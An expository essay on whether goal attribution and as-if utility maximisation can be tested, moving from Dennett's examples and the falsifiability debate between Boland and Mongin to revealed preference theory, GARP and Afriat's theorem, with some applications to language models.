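# Can it be tested whether an agent has a goal? As-if optimisation and the attribution of utility functions

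## What it means to say that a system acts as if it had a goal

Goal attribution is the claim that a system has a certain goal, used to describe, explain or predict what the system does. Economists attribute goals to shoppers and firms, biologists to animals, and engineers to AI systems. They often add the words "as if", saying for example that a firm behaves as if it were maximising profit, whether or not anyone in the firm calculates how to. Researchers disagree about whether observation could ever show such a claim to be false. The question is harder when the agent makes mistakes, because a mistake can look just like the pursuit of another goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that nobody has yet established a reliable method for attributing goals to artificial agents.

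*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer.

Newtonian physics predicts the whole path of a falling stone, including where it lands. An observer can also say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but then has to explain why its path is a parabola and not some other curve. If a table is in the way, the stone comes to rest on the table. The observer may reply that the stone only wanted to reach the nearest surface, but that goal was chosen afterwards to fit what happened.

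A thermostat is a borderline case. We can describe it by a rule (if the temperature is below the setting, close the heating switch) or by a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. They also predict the same behaviour in ordinary use, but their predictions differ if somebody rewires the system so that closing the switch cools the room. A plain thermostat will keep closing the switch while the room gets colder, which fits the rule but not the goal. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this kind of difference to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

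The game-playing computer is one component of AlphaGo, a go program from the AI company DeepMind. This component is a neural network that takes a board position and returns a move without searching through future positions, so it is as purely reactive as the thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" fits on one line and helps an opponent predict its play. The opponent usually still can't predict the exact next move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes this point about chess, where assuming a sensible opponent cuts the many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

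So the goal adds nothing for the stone, little for the thermostat and a lot for the go program. Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation that compares two descriptions of a system. A "device" description gives its input-output mapping, and an "agent" description gives the function it optimises. They start from even odds between the two and use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour. The answer depends partly on which descriptions the observer counts as simple beforehand, and they acknowledge that it is relative to the observer.

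Attributing a goal can also group together behaviours that have no single physical explanation. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, so a purely physiological account would miss what they have in common. The thermostat's episodes, by contrast, all run through the same switch, so a physical account can group them without mentioning a goal.

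### The four parts of an attribution

"It wants to win" predicts no move by itself. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give a homely example: Franz leaves his office and buys a cappuccino at Starbucks. The explanation is that he prefers to drink coffee, that he believes there is coffee at Starbucks and none in the office, and that going is therefore the rational thing to do. It also takes for granted that he was free to go. Any goal attribution that yields a prediction has these parts: a goal, some beliefs, a set of available options, and a decision rule, which is the procedure, perfect or faulty, that leads from the agent's goals and beliefs to its actions. (Some authors call the decision rule a planner.)

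Observation can test an agent's supposed goal, beliefs, options and decision rule only jointly. If together they imply that Franz will go out, and he stays in, at least one of them is wrong, but his staying in does not show which. If he does go out, the goal we attributed to him may still be wrong, since he may dislike coffee and go to Starbucks to see a friend.

An observer says that Anna wants coffee and predicts that she will stop at the café on her way to work, but she walks past it. The observer could explain this by changing the attribution in any of four ways.

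| Part changed | What the observer now says | What the observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anna does not want coffee this morning | Whether she accepts a free cup at work |
| Belief | She wants coffee but thinks the café is shut | Whether she turns back on hearing that it is open |
| Options | She wants coffee, but the café really is shut | Whether the door opens |
| Decision rule | She wants coffee, knows she can get it, and walks past absent-mindedly | Whether she stops on most other mornings |

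The checks help, but most of them depend on assumptions about the agent's other beliefs and desires. Telling Anna that the café is open tests her belief only if she still wants coffee and trusts the person who tells her.

Researchers have built formal versions of this case. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a hungry student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. They argue that the best explanation is that the student most wanted a Mexican truck, which was absent, and thought it might be behind the building. They call the inference "ill-posed" because many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. The available options matter as much in a restaurant task from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025),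 in which an agent walks until it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then goes back to a Chinese one. The same walk suggests a strong preference for the Japanese restaurant if it is closed, but weak or inconsistent preferences if it is open.

Changing the decision rule can even reverse the conclusion about the goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers an agent who walks to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. Under a model that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, these walks suggest that the agent prefers doughnuts. Under a model that also allows for temptation, in which an agent can set out for the café but give in when near the doughnut shop, the same walks weakly favour the opposite conclusion, with a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

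### The basic terms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent supposedly prefers. One that scores single steps is usually called a reward function. Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to Anna, walking straight on is worth 4, and trying a locked door is worth 0. If she thinks the café is open with probability p, trying the door has an expected utility of 10p, and a perfect maximiser tries it whenever p is above 0.4. Walking past is therefore consistent with valuing coffee at 10 and thinking the probability is 0.3, but also with valuing coffee at only 3 and being certain that the café is open. In general, if coffee is worth u, the observer learns only that u × p is at most 4.

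Even that much assumes a perfect decision rule. Evans and colleagues use a common imperfect rule, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and approaches perfect maximisation as α grows. If coffee is again worth 10 to Anna, she is 90% sure that the café is open, and α is 0.2, she will still walk past about 27% of the time. The observer in this example knows the form of the rule. If the rule could take any form, the observer could not tell the agent's goals from its mistakes, however much behaviour they saw.

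A policy specifies what a system does, or the probability of each thing it might do, in every situation it can meet. The system's goal, beliefs, options and decision rule together produce the policy, and an observer normally sees only a sample of it. As-if optimisation is behaviour that matches what a maximiser of some quantity would do, whether or not anything inside the system computes that quantity. The same behaviour may fit more than one goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist who asks whether a robot's behaviour is consistent with trying to achieve some goal, and who wants to find every such goal if there are several.

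The empirical content of a claim is the set of possible observations that it rules out, and a claim with no empirical content is untestable. "Anna buys coffee whenever she passes an open café" rules out her passing one without buying coffee, but "Anna does whatever she most wants" rules out nothing unless we also specify what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an attribution "empirically unconstrained" if its truth would make no difference to behaviour. A claim can also lack content because of the circumstances. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so staying put is the best it can do for that goal or any other. The paper also describes a mouse in a maze without cheese, where every route serves the mouse's supposed goal equally well.

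Power is the probability that a test detects an agent that is not maximising anything, such as a random chooser. A claim can have plenty of content even if the test of it has little power. A mouse that turns at random at a fork with cheese on one side will find the cheese half the time, so a test with one fork has a power of only 50%. If the test has ten forks and requires every turn to be right, a random mouse passes once in 1,024 attempts. But real mice make mistakes. If the experimenter allows up to two wrong turns in ten, a random mouse passes about 5% of the time, and with up to four allowed, about 38%.

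### Whether, which and how well

Whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, and how well it pursues that goal are three separate questions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, is about which goal a system optimises. They instead measure the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal at all, by scoring how well a candidate goal predicts its actions. On their measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, even though the first mouse never gets the cheese. The cheese's position predicts both mice's behaviour perfectly, and neither pattern is likely to be an accident.

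The question of which goal a system has can be refined almost indefinitely. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse that reaches the cheese wanted that piece or any piece, and whether it wanted to eat the cheese now or just secure it for later. Dennett observes that a thermostat's control mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. It is therefore not obvious that the thermostat's goal was ever about temperature.

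How well a system pursues a goal depends on what it is capable of. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare performance with what the system could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score within its capabilities − random score)

Suppose random building gives a tower of 15 cm, a language model builds one of 17 cm, and its skill at measuring and stacking blocks would have allowed 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. Everitt and colleagues estimated the height a model's skills would allow by testing each skill separately. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The instructions specified what to build, so the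 goal used for scoring was fixed in advance.

Without a goal fixed in this way, it is hard to answer one question without also answering the others. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small mazes towards a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This behaviour could reflect a weak second goal of collecting keys, a false belief that a door lay ahead, or clumsy pursuit of the one goal in the instructions.

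How much this ambiguity matters depends on what a goal attribution claims to begin with, and there are four main views of that.

- The claim excludes nothing. Whatever a system does, somebody can write down a utility function which that behaviour maximises, so no observation could count against the bare statement that it maximises something.
- The claim concerns consistency of choice. Revealed preference theory, as Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sums it up, holds that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour, and to attribute a utility function is to say that an agent's choices fit together as a maximiser's would.
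- The claim stands or falls by what it predicts. This is instrumentalism about goals, best known from Dennett's "intentional stance", and it asks for no inner state that matches the goal.
- The claim concerns states inside the agent. Mentalism holds that preferences and goals are real inner states which cause choices and are not exhausted by them, and Dietrich and List, who defend it, put such states on a par with electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly either.

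## The view that the claim cannot be tested because it excludes nothing

A sceptic about goal attribution can start from a recipe that turns any behaviour into perfect maximisation. Take a deterministic policy, meaning one that fixes a single action for every situation the system can meet. Call the complete sequence of what the system senses and does its history. Now give a utility of 1 to every history in which the system acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. The policy is optimal for this utility function, and the proof takes three lines:

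1. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1.
2. A system that follows the policy produces only histories that follow it, so its expected utility is exactly 1, whatever its surroundings do.
3. Therefore no other policy does better.

Suppose Anna passes an open café on ten mornings and stops only on the second, third and seventh. The recipe assigns a utility of 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to the other 1,023 possible sequences, so Anna maximises this function perfectly. If she had also stopped on the fourth morning, the recipe would have produced a different function, which she would also have maximised perfectly.

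A single departure from its sequence refutes any one of these functions. But the claim that Anna maximises some function rules out nothing, because every sequence has its own function. The claim also doesn't help predict what she will do. After six mornings, 16 of the functions still fit, and eight of them require her to stop on the seventh morning while the other eight require her to walk past.

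The recipe works only for a deterministic policy, so it doesn't cover the case where Anna tosses a coin each morning. In that case the sceptic can use a function that gives every history the same utility. Every policy is optimal for that function, including tossing a coin.

One objection is that people who talk about Anna's goals mean outcomes like drinking coffee, whereas the recipe treats the entire record of her behaviour as the outcome. The sceptic can agree and still reply that the claim "she maximises something" does not rule this out.

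### Boland's argument from logical form

Boland (1992), in *The principles of economics*, restates an argument he first published in 1981, when some economists were attacking the assumption that people maximise. Herbert Simon held that people settle for what is good enough, and Harvey Leibenstein held that they frequently fail to maximise. Boland thought that neither could ever prove his claim, because the assumption has the logical form "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize."

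One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it. Finding a unicorn would prove "there is a unicorn", but no failed search can refute it, because the unicorn may be somewhere nobody has looked. The claim "for every metal there is some acid that dissolves it" combines "all" with "some", so it has both difficulties. A metal that no acid has dissolved so far may still dissolve in one nobody has tried. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins concluded in the 1950s that such "all-and-some" statements can be neither proved nor refuted if they range over infinitely many things.

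Boland applied this to maximisation. A critic who claims that a consumer maximises nothing has to rule out everything she might be maximising, and a defender can always ask how the critic knows. Even Simon's alternative can easily be redescribed as maximisation. If a person takes the first acceptable flat because looking further would cost too much, she is minimising the cost of her search, and Boland notes that minimising a cost is maximisation under another description.

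In his view, the assumption that people maximise may well be false, but nobody will ever be able to show it. He therefore does not regard it as a tautology, like "I am here or I am not here", which could not be false. He calls it metaphysical because of how economists use it. They have put it beyond question so that they can build models on it.

### Mongin's counterexample

Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, answers that Watkins's rule is wrong and that utility theory is a counterexample. He first makes Boland's "something" precise by taking the claim to be that every consumer's preferences can be represented by a continuous function. A theorem shows that this is equivalent to four conditions on the preferences. One is transitivity, which requires that a consumer who ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, also ranks a at least as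 high as c. Mongin infers these rankings from her actual choices.

Suppose, then, that Anna strictly prefers coffee to tea, chooses tea over juice, and chooses juice over coffee. Any utility function V that fitted her choices would have to satisfy

V(coffee) > V(tea) ≥ V(juice) ≥ V(coffee),

and so V(coffee) would have to be greater than itself. Nobody needs to search through the infinitely many candidate functions, because three choices eliminate all of them together. (GARP is a condition of the same kind for choices from budgets.)

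Mongin borrows an example from Simon that shows where Watkins went wrong. The claim that there is a constant k such that y = kx in every observation does not specify k, and there are infinitely many candidates, but two observations can refute it. If y is 2 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2, no single k fits both. Reversing the order gives the claim that for every observation there is a k such that y = kx. No data can conflict with this claim as long as x is never zero, because k may be different each time. So it matters whether the unobserved quantity has to stay the same across observations. In the same way, Anna's choices could refute the claim that one utility function fits them all, but not the claim that each choice maximises some function at the time.

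Boland replied that his argument was about how economists use the hypothesis. When one function fails, its defender can always assert that another exists that does not fail, and Boland doubted that any evidence could stop this. But in a note citing Mongin in the 1992 book, he granted that the hypothesis may become refutable once somebody completes it with assumptions about the function. His remaining disagreement with Mongin is over whether a defender must stand by the completed version when the evidence goes against it.

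Boland's reply alone doesn't deal with Anna's cycle. The contradiction holds for every function defined on coffee, tea and juice, so proposing another one doesn't help. The defender has to change something else as well, perhaps by saying that Anna's tastes changed between choices, or that the coffee she turned down was not the same option as the coffee she took.

Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, argue that Boland's all-and-some reading of the hypothesis does not withstand scrutiny, and they reject Mongin's claim that the hypothesis is falsifiable when read this way. They also find Boland's defence of a metaphysical core unconvincing from the wider perspective of the philosophy of science.

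### What counts as the same option

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) reach Boland's conclusion by a different argument in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper. They begin by rejecting his logic, using an absurd claim about baldness: everyone who grows up outside a clinical environment breathes in, during their first year, some pollutant that makes all who are exposed to it at that age completely bald by 25. This is an all-and-some statement about infinite classes, yet anyone over 25 with hair refutes it.

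Dasgupta and colleagues also reject the economist Bruce Caldwell's argument that the hypothesis is empty because it does not specify what people maximise. Caldwell said that people might as well be maximising "glitch", when nobody knows what glitch is. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that a person who maximises glitch, whatever it is, must still choose in line with a single ranking of her options. If she takes an apple when she could have had an orange, and later takes an orange when she could have had the apple, no single ranking without ties accounts for both choices.

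Their own reason for thinking the hypothesis untestable is that an observer can't tell what the agent counts as the same option. They describe a consumer who sometimes chooses beef stew over rice salad and sometimes the reverse. He looks inconsistent until we learn that he eats stew in cold weather and salad in hot weather. On this fuller description he has four options, and one ranking of them fits everything he does. They also describe a party guest who takes an apple from a tray holding several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when only one apple is left, perhaps because she thinks it rude to take the last one.

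Any choice has infinitely many features that might matter to the person who makes it, so an observer who finds an inconsistency can't rule out that considering some further feature would remove it. Apparent consistency doesn't prove that a person is maximising either, because her choices might conflict if we described the options as she sees them. Dasgupta and colleagues allow one exception, in which the observer controls every conceivable feature of the situation and knows that this control is complete, but they doubt that anyone could even describe such an experiment coherently.

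Games raise a related difficulty, because a player chooses a strategy but cares about the outcome, which also depends on the opponent. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game in which a player chooses a when a, b and c are available, but switches to c when the unused b is removed. No fixed ranking of a and c explains both choices. But removing b changes what the opponent will do, and c is then her best response. An observer who saw only her own choices would wrongly conclude that she had stopped maximising.

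Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are instances of the general problem of joint testing, which philosophers call the Duhem-Quine thesis. If that were the only difficulty, goal attributions would be no harder to test than claims in any other science. Most redescriptions also have testable consequences. If the guest is being polite, she should be more willing to take the last apple when nobody else wants fruit. The diner should go back to stew when the weather turns cold again.

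A defender can answer each failed check by redescribing the options further. But if coffee on the third of March is a different good from coffee on the fourth, Anna never faces the same option twice, and no two of her choices can conflict. The hypothesis then survives only because any choices she made would count as consistent. The defender has returned to the recipe for utilities of 1 and 0, which also treats every detail of what happens as part of the outcome.

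### A version that includes beliefs

The defender can also appeal to the agent's beliefs. The economist George Shackle argued that maximisation is impossible because nobody can have the knowledge it requires. Boland answered that consumers only have to think their view of the matter is true, so false beliefs do not prevent them from maximising.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* how far this freedom extends. They assume a theorist who knows a system's full policy, not just a sample of its behaviour, so more behavioural data would not help with any question the theorist can't settle.

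The theorist then looks for a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensory inputs and a signal marking whether the system has succeeded. The system does not observe the success signal. The environment represents the system's supposed beliefs about its surroundings, and the signal represents its supposed goal. If no other policy has a higher probability than the system's own of succeeding at least once in this environment, the theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system.

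A robot that turns left whenever it sees a red light might believe that there is an apple to the left of every red light, and want the apple. Or it might believe that turning right would set off a trap, and want to avoid the trap. Both readings are permissible, and neither has to resemble the robot's real surroundings, because the definition doesn't refer to them.

The first result is that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. If success is equally likely whatever a system does, every policy is optimal, so any system can be interpreted as an agent that believes it is in a world like that.

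One could try to exclude the trivial readings by requiring that the beliefs and goal make the system's behaviour the only optimal policy. A theorist who knew them could then work out everything the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones.

Every deterministic system meets it, as the following example shows. In some environment, every sensory input is possible at every step. As long as the system has acted exactly as its policy prescribes, each step brings a one-in-two chance of success, but after one wrong action success is impossible. A system that keeps to its policy is certain to succeed eventually. A system that follows the policy for three steps and goes wrong on the fourth succeeds with a probability of only 1 − (1/2)³, or 0.875. Every deviation that could actually occur lowers the probability of success,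 so the policy is the only optimal one. This is the recipe from the beginning of the section, with the system now believing that any other action would end its chance of success.

Random systems fail the stricter demand that a system's policy be the only optimal one, because a mixture of policies can't do better than every policy in it. If a mouse turns left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, its probability of success is 0.7 times that of always turning left plus 0.3 times that of always turning right. If one direction is better, the mouse would do better to choose it every time, and if both are equally good, always turning left does just as well as the mixture.

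None of this separates agents from other things. A clockwork toy passes the test because it is deterministic, while an animal or a person whose behaviour is partly random fails it.

Watching the system over time to see whether its attributed beliefs respond sensibly to evidence does not provide a test either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment now, then whatever the system goes on to sense and do, the rest of the policy will be optimal for an updated version of the same teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, though the attributed beliefs also assume that the system has not yet succeeded.

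*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the less technical companion paper, shows why with an example. An agent's first step has a probability of, say, 0.9 of succeeding and putting it in environment X. If the step fails, the agent ends up in environment Y. It can't tell X from Y, and success now requires action A in X but action B in Y. Since the agent needs to succeed only once, its choice matters only if the first step failed, so it should choose B. To an observer, it looks like an agent that is sure it is in Y, although the odds are nine to one against. Once we allow for this, every system can be interpreted as having beliefs that change coherently, so the demand for coherence excludes nothing.

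Limits on an agent's abilities can change these results. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she drives past both. The best driver without memory exits with a probability of one half each time and succeeds a quarter of the time. So a random policy can be the only optimal one among policies with the same limitation. In the version of the puzzle that McGregor and colleagues study, we also can't attribute beliefs that update in the way just described.

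McGregor and colleagues question whether behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes the result about deterministic systems as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the natural idea that agents' behaviour has some special feature that a test could look for. It also presents the result as a challenge for the Bayesian method of Orseau and colleagues, which, according to McGregor and colleagues, assumes that there are already well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

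Their framework identifies which attributions are consistent with a system's behaviour but cannot rank them. They do not conclude that all these attributions are equally good. They suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does will "rarely if ever be fruitful", and they expect bounded rationality to help identify the better attributions.

### From "some function" to a stated one

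The sceptic is right about the unrestricted claim. If we may attribute to a system any utility function over any history, or any belief about any world, then "this system maximises something" has no empirical content, and even complete knowledge of the system's behaviour could not test it.

A narrower claim need not be empty too. Some curve passes through any ten points on a graph, provided that no two of them lie on the same vertical line, but we can still test whether the points lie on a straight line. It takes at least three points to refute that claim. Mongin's cycle works in the same way, because it holds the options and the function fixed while the choices accumulate.

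Boland distinguishes explaining behaviour from explaining it away. Someone who takes maximisation for granted can always explain away an irrational-looking choice by finding a more complicated utility function. To explain the choice, an economist has to state the form of the function in advance and accept that it may turn out to be wrong. The sceptic can still ask what justifies choosing that form, since the behaviour is equally consistent with the functions that the economist left out.

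## The view that the claim is about consistency of choice

Economists who use revealed preference theory reply that they need to assume very little. They assume that an agent ranks her options, keeps the same ranking from one choice to the next, and prefers more to less, but they assume nothing about what she ranks highest. On this view, the claim that Anna maximises utility is false if no single ranking could have produced all her choices.

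The theory began as an attempt to do without utility, which most economists in the 1930s thought nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of the "last vestiges of utility analysis" (quoted in Beck's history of the theory). He proposed a rule about purchases, which economists now call the weak axiom. If Anna buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should never buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

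The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so it does not rule out cycles of three or more. Suppose Anna has 2 to spend on a drink each day, and the price of a cup changes as follows.

| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Anna buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | Coffee |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | Tea |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | Juice |

No two of these choices conflict. On Monday, for instance, she chose coffee over tea, but on Tuesday, when she bought tea, she couldn't afford coffee. But the three choices together form the same cycle as in Mongin's counterexample. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that rules out cycles of any length. He also showed that this is the strongest possible test of utility maximisation based on choices, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

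Both men assumed that the observer knows what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, but a real observer has only a list of purchases. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out what an observer can infer from such a list. In 1982, Hal Varian made Afriat's results easier to follow, named the central condition GARP, and supplied a fast algorithm for checking it.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

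When Anna buys a basket, she reveals a preference for it over every other basket that would have cost her no more. If the other basket would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought that basket and something extra. GARP requires that no circle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. A circle without a strict preference is allowed, since Anna may be indifferent between the baskets in it.

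In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen and colleagues introduce this condition with an example of two fruit budgets, then apply it to worms. Anna has 8 to spend on each of two trips to the market, and the prices of oranges and apples swap between trips.

| Trip | Price of an orange | Price of an apple | Anna buys | Cost of her other basket |
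|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 oranges, 2 apples | 7 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 oranges, 3 apples | 7 |

Each basket cost Anna 8 when she bought it and would have cost 7 on the other trip. On the first trip, she could have had the second basket plus one more apple for the same money. If more is better, she must like the first basket more than the second. But on the second trip she could have had the first basket plus one more orange for the same money, so she must also like the second basket more than the first. No utility function can satisfy both conditions, and her choices violate GARP.

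The argument needs to assume, at least in a weak sense, that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that otherwise a constant utility function, like the one the sceptic used for Anna's coin tosses, would fit any list of purchases. To exclude it, we need only the very weak assumption that for every basket there is another very close to it that Anna would like better. Economists call this local non-satiation.

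Afriat's theorem is that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some locally non-satiated utility function fits it. Mongin's argument is enough to prove that a list satisfies GARP if such a function fits it. A list that violates GARP contains a circle of preferences, at least one of them strict, so a utility function that fitted it would have to give some basket more utility than itself.

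The other half is more surprising, because it requires constructing a utility function from nothing but the purchases. For each trip t, we look for two numbers. The first, u(t), will be the utility of the basket that Anna bought. The second, λ(t), must be positive and represents how much utility an extra unit of money would have given her. For every pair of trips s and t, the numbers must satisfy

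u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at trip t's prices − amount spent on trip t).

In Anna's case no such numbers exist. Her first trip would require u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1), and her second would require u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2). Adding the two gives λ(1) + λ(2) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both must be positive. The hard step in the proof is to show that suitable numbers always exist when the purchases satisfy GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues do this by calculating each number from those before it.

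Each trip t gives an estimate of the utility of any basket x, namely u(t) plus λ(t) times what x would have cost on that trip minus what Anna spent, with the subtraction done first. Let U(x) be the lowest of these estimates. If Anna bought x on trip t, that trip's estimate is u(t), and the inequalities guarantee that no other trip gives a lower one, so U(x) is u(t). Any other basket she could have afforded on trip t would have cost no more than the one she bought, so trip t's estimate for it is at most u(t), and its utility, which is the lowest estimate, is also at most u(t). Anna therefore chose the best basket she could afford on every trip.

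Suppose Anna had bought 2 oranges and 4 apples on the first trip, and 4 oranges and 2 apples on the second. Each basket would have cost 10 on the other trip, so neither choice reveals a preference between the two baskets. If we set both utilities to 8 and both values of λ to 1, the construction makes the utility of a basket equal to its cost at whichever of the two sets of prices makes it cheaper. Both of her baskets have a utility of 8, and no basket within her budget on either trip has a higher utility.

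This construction produces a function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Concave means roughly that extra fruit never becomes more valuable to Anna as she gets more of it. So if any locally non-satiated function fits a list of purchases, one with these three properties fits too. An economist can therefore assume all three without ruling out any further lists of purchases made at fixed prices.

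The function in the theorem need not be unique. Anna's consistent purchases also maximise the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples. Both functions fit everything she has bought so far, but they give different predictions about what she would buy next. If an orange cost 3 and an apple 1, and she had 12 to spend, she would buy 12 apples and no oranges according to the first function, and 2 oranges and 6 apples according to the second.

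*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) relies on both features of the theorem. It proposes checking language models for consistency by giving them made-up budgets. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient, a model that passes cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same answers. But consistency doesn't restrict what the model is maximising, and Andrews warns that the objective could be terrible.

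Passing a GARP test also shows nothing about how an agent makes its choices. A shopper who out of habit always spends half her money on oranges and half on apples maximises the product of the two quantities, whatever the prices. She will pass every GARP test without ever comparing two baskets. Revealed preference theorists don't regard this as a false positive, because by "she maximises utility" they mean only that her choices are consistent.

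A failure is harder to interpret, because Anna's tastes may have changed between her two trips. An experimenter can reduce this risk by collecting all the choices in one sitting. With language models, it is also unclear what counts as one agent, since the same model can answer as a cautious retiree or as a teenager. Andrews suggests assigning the model one role and testing for consistency only within that role.

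### Afriat's efficiency index

GARP is pass-or-fail, and a single mistake can be enough to fail it, so in 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how serious a failure is. The observer multiplies Anna's budget by a fraction e before working out which other baskets she could have afforded. The efficiency index is the largest e at which her choices no longer contradict one another.

If e is 0.9, Anna's budget of 8 shrinks to 7.2. The basket she turned down on each trip cost 7, so she could still have afforded it with money to spare, and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.875, the budget is exactly 7. Neither basket is now strictly cheaper than the budget, so both revealed preferences are weak and the contradiction disappears. Her efficiency index is therefore 0.875, which can be read as meaning that her choices are consistent if we allow her to waste an eighth of her money.

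The index depends only on the most serious contradiction in the data, so if Anna made a hundred more purchases, all consistent with each other and with these two, her index would still be 0.875. With these two budgets, the index cannot fall below 0.5, so its value is not a mark out of 1, though it is easy to misread as one. Anna's index would have been 0.5 if she had spent everything on oranges when they were expensive and then everything on apples when they were expensive. She would have bought 4 oranges and then 4 apples, and each purchase would have cost 4 on the other trip.

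Andrews describes a technical flaw in the index that appears when a basket costs exactly as much as the budget. Suppose Anna buys 3 oranges and 2 apples on the first trip, as before, but buys 2⅔ of each fruit on the second. The second basket costs 8 at either set of prices. She reveals a weak preference for the first basket on the first trip and a strict preference for the second basket on the second, so she violates GARP. But if we shrink her first budget by even the smallest amount, she can no longer afford the second basket on that trip, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 1, the same as a perfectly consistent shopper's. Drawing the prices at random avoids the problem, since exact ties then have a probability of zero.

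Another family of measures is based on how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistency. In the original example, the trader buys each basket when it costs 7 and sells it to Anna on the trip when she is willing to pay 8 for it. He makes 2 out of the 16 that she spends, or 12.5%. With the tied basket he makes 1 out of 16, so this measure detects the violation that the efficiency index missed. But it can change abruptly. If Anna's second basket were very slightly different, with 2.7 oranges and 2.65 apples, it would have cost 8.05 on the first trip, which is more than she had. She would then satisfy GARP, and the trader's profit would fall from 6.25% to zero.

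### How often a random chooser passes

Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that economists should check how often someone who chooses at random would fail a consistency test. His random shopper spends the whole budget and is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line.

The two budget lines in the fruit example cross at 2⅔ oranges and 2⅔ apples. Two choices violate GARP only if each lies on the part of its line that the shopper could also have afforded on the other trip.

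- On the first trip, the shopper can buy between 0 and 4 oranges. The choice could help to produce a violation only if it includes more than 2⅔ of them, which is a third of the line.
- On the second trip, the shopper can buy between 0 and 8 oranges. The choice now has to include fewer than 2⅔, which is again a third of the line.

The probability that a random shopper commits a violation is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so the test has a power of only 11%.

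By the same calculation, a random shopper scores below Anna's index of 0.875 only if both baskets would have cost less than 7 on the other trip, which has probability 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. So 15 out of 16 random shoppers would do at least as well as Anna. If the experimenter passes everybody with an index of at least 0.95, the probability of catching a random shopper falls from 11% to 9%.

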